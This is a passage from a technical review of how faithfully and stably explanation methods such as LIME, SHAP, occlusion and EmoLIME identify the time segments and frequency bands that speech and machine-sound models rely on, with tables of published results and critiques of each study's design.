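| Bubble noise | 65.02 |

This is fairly good evidence that the kind of ranking an equally weighted surrogate produces can identify regions the recogniser needs. The choice of target also matters, since the version of SPES that imitated the probability of one class or token, as surrogates usually do, scored five points lower.

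The comparison with bubble noise is less fair because the test sets regions to zero, as SPES does, while the bubble method covers them with noise. When Trinh and Mandel evaluated bubble maps, their test favoured the bubble method because it also covered regions with noise. SPES also used 20,000 masks and the bubble method only 1,000, though SPES still did better when both used 1,000.

Zeros were less unnatural for this recogniser than they might be for others, because its training included SpecAugment, which blanks out whole stripes of time or frequency in the spectrogram so that the recogniser learns to cope with gaps. But a spectrogram with thousands of scattered holes instead of stripes would still have been unfamiliar.

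Ranjan and colleagues ran a deletion test on LIME itself when they compared eight methods on two current recognisers. LIME came last on all five measures for both recognisers. The table gives some of the results for Whisper-large-v3, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Lower values are better for deletion and infidelity. Infidelity is the mismatch between the importance scores and how the output responds to random changes.

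| Method | Deletion | Infidelity | Overlap with the spoken word | Stability under slight noise or time shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| SHAP | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Masking one stretch of time at a time | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| LEAF-X | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

LEAF-X, Ranjan and colleagues' own method, estimates importance from the recogniser's internal attention weights. Masking one stretch of audio at a time, which needs no surrogate, did better than LIME on every measure. The small gap between LIME and SHAP could be due to chance, because deletion and infidelity scores varied by about 0.03 to 0.07 between runs.

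It is unclear whether a higher or lower deletion score is better. Ranjan and colleagues define the score from the drop in a token's log probability, which should be larger for a better explanation, but they treat lower scores as better. Their rescaling presumably reverses the direction. If it doesn't, LIME's 0.72 is the best score in the column. LIME also ranks last on infidelity, which doesn't have this problem. All the scores concern stretches of time, so they don't measure how well LIME ranks frequencies.

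### Removing frequency bands from machine sounds

The test closest to the question about frequency bands comes from factory monitoring. In *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026) examined a network that assigns anomaly scores to recordings of machines such as fans, gearboxes and valves. They divided the 0–8 kHz range into five bands of 1,600 Hz, set one band at a time to zero, and recorded how much the anomaly score changed. They calculated the rank correlation between these changes and the importance that each of four explanation methods gave to the bands.

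| Method | Correlation over all 14 machine types | Range across machine types |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.884 | 0.529 to 0.976 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | −0.253 to 0.922 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.530 | 0.353 to 0.949 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.400 | 0.090 to 0.751 |

Occlusion covers small patches of the spectrogram one after another and measures the change in output. The other three methods calculate importance from the network's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. Buck and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours occlusion, because the test also removes content and measures the effect.

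None of the four methods fits a surrogate. A LIME surrogate with the same five bands and the same zeros would pass this test automatically if its weighting were narrow enough, because its coefficients would then be the same changes in output that the test uses as ground truth. The test would be more informative for a surrogate with wide weighting or a global surrogate fitted to natural recordings, since either could rank the bands differently.

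Two problems make the exact numbers less certain. Buck and colleagues write in one place that they retrained the network after removing each band, but their formula for the change in output only masks the input. A retrained network can learn to use the remaining bands, so retraining would measure how replaceable a band is, which may differ from how much the original network used it. Some of the reported p-values also don't fit the correlations. For SmoothGrad, the paper reports a correlation of 0.751 with a p-value of 0.542 for valves, but a correlation of 0.090 with a p-value that rounds to zero for bandsaws.

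The study also shows that a band can influence a model without helping it. When Buck and colleagues trained and tested the network without the highest band, the area under the curve rose from 73.5% to 76.8% on one group of machines and fell from 72% to 69% on another. A faithful explanation would assign importance to a band that makes the model's predictions worse, so a drop in accuracy isn't a suitable test of faithfulness in such cases.

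### Agreement between repeated explanations

Stability is the easiest of the three standards to test, because the test does not require knowing which features a model actually uses. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, trained wav2vec 2.0 nine times on each of several tasks, changing only the random starting point. The tasks were to identify a speaker's gender, the speaker, and the action, object and location in a spoken command. All versions were at least 99% accurate on average and almost always gave the same answers, so the researchers assumed that the versions used similar features and that a reliable method should explain them similarly.

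They tested LIME, which fits a linear surrogate, and three methods that don't: feature ablation, which removes one component at a time, and two gradient-based methods, saliency and integrated gradients. For each recording, they compared the 20% of components ranked most important between every pair of versions. Two random rankings would share about 20% of these components.

With 10-millisecond components, LIME was in most cases barely better than random. Integrated gradients was generally the most consistent method, but its overlap stayed below 50% for most tasks. Averaging the scores within each word afterwards didn't help. Agreement became much higher only when Shen and colleagues removed whole words instead of 10-millisecond components, and only for the spoken commands. For those commands, it was lower for location than for action and object.

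They suggest that each tiny slice of sound has a small, noisy effect because its neighbours contain much the same information. LIME has a further problem under equal weighting. If a model needs every slice of a word, those slices get coefficients close to zero, like the slices of hiss in the earlier example. The coefficients are also small if the model can do without any single slice. Random variation then determines the ranking unless there are very many masks. SPES used hundreds of patches per second and still did well in its deletion test, but it needed 20,000 masks for each recording.

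The explanations could be right despite their low agreement, because nine models that give the same answers may use different features, especially when a task like gender identification offers redundant cues throughout the recording. There is some sign that the models differ. On the few recordings that at least one version got wrong, agreement between the gender classifiers was only 0.356, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Explaining the same version twice with new random masks would show how much of the disagreement between explanations comes from LIME's sampling and how much from the models.

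Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Explanations for Automatic Speech Recognition*, compared explanations across recognisers that differ much more: Google's online service, Sphinx and DeepSpeech. For each of 100 recordings, they added frames in LIME's order of importance until the selected frames alone produced an acceptable transcription. When the transcription had to match the original word for word, LIME's selection for Google's recogniser shared 92% of its frames with the selection for Sphinx and 89% with that for DeepSpeech. Under a looser rule based on meaning, the overlaps were 80% and 67%.

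Large selections make high agreement easy to reach. One of the competing methods selected 92% of frames on average under the strict rule, and two random selections of that size would share 92% of their frames. LIME's selections were also large, so their size probably explains much of its agreement scores. Wu and colleagues fitted LIME to only 100 altered recordings, using 32-millisecond frames. A five-second recording has about 156 such frames, so there would be more coefficients than examples. It is also unclear why three different recognisers should rely on the same frames.

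EmoLIME tests the stability of coefficients for frequency bands. The researchers trained two classifiers on each of three collections of emotional speech, one in German and two in English. They explained ten recordings per emotion and used a statistical test to check whether two sets of coefficients could come from the same distribution. They found no significant difference in 8 of 12 comparisons between the two classifiers trained on the same collection, and in 9 of 24 comparisons between collections. They conclude that EmoLIME is more robust to a change of model than to a change of dataset.

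The test used only ten recordings per set and eight coefficients per recording, so it could easily miss real differences, and "no significant difference" is weak evidence of agreement. The two classifiers differed significantly for three of the four emotions in the German recordings but for none in one of the English collections.

The differences between collections aren't necessarily a fault of the explanations. The researchers trained separate classifiers on each collection, so both the classifier and the recordings changed. Even for one fixed linear classifier, a LIME coefficient depends on how far the recording's content is from the fill. If one collection has more energy above 4 kHz, the high bands should get different coefficients, and a method whose coefficients stayed the same might be less faithful.

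### Which tests apply to frequency-band coefficients

| Test | Standard | Linear surrogate? | Frequency components? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, phonemes in TIMIT | Plausibility | Yes | No |
| Fucci and colleagues, phonetic cues | Plausibility | No | Yes |
| EmoLIME, emotional speech | Plausibility, stability | Yes | Yes, eight bands |
| Praher and colleagues, altered music | Faithfulness | Yes | Yes, four ranges combined with five time segments |
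| Fucci and colleagues, SPES deletion | Faithfulness | No, but the same ranking as one kind of surrogate | Yes, small patches |
| Buck and colleagues, machine sounds | Faithfulness | No | Yes, five bands |
| Ranjan and colleagues, eight methods | All three | Yes, LIME | No |
| Shen and colleagues, repeated training | Stability | Yes, LIME | No |
| Wu and colleagues, three recognisers | Stability | Yes, LIME | No |

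Only EmoLIME fits a surrogate with one coefficient per frequency band to a speech model, and its developers didn't test faithfulness. Praher and colleagues tested the faithfulness of a surrogate with frequency components, but on music. The SPES results come from speech and include frequency, but they apply to surrogates only because the rankings are equivalent. All three concern single predictions, and none of the tests in the table evaluates a global surrogate of a speech recogniser.

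None of these speech studies planted a known frequency cue either. In music, Haunschmid and colleagues did something similar by training classifiers to mistake drums for guitars. Wilming and colleagues planted both signals and suppressors in images. Buck and colleagues mention work that removed frequency bands to see which ones a detector of synthetic speech depended on, but that work didn't compare the results with any explanation.

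Researchers could easily plant a cue in speech, for instance by adding a faint tone at 6 kHz to most of the happy recordings before training an emotion classifier. They would first have to confirm that the classifier relied on the tone, by removing it from happy recordings and adding it to sad ones. They could then check whether the surrogate gave its largest coefficient to the band around 6 kHz. They could also add a second tone that usually accompanied the first, and check separately that the classifier ignored it, to test whether the surrogate gave weight to a correlated band that the classifier didn't use.
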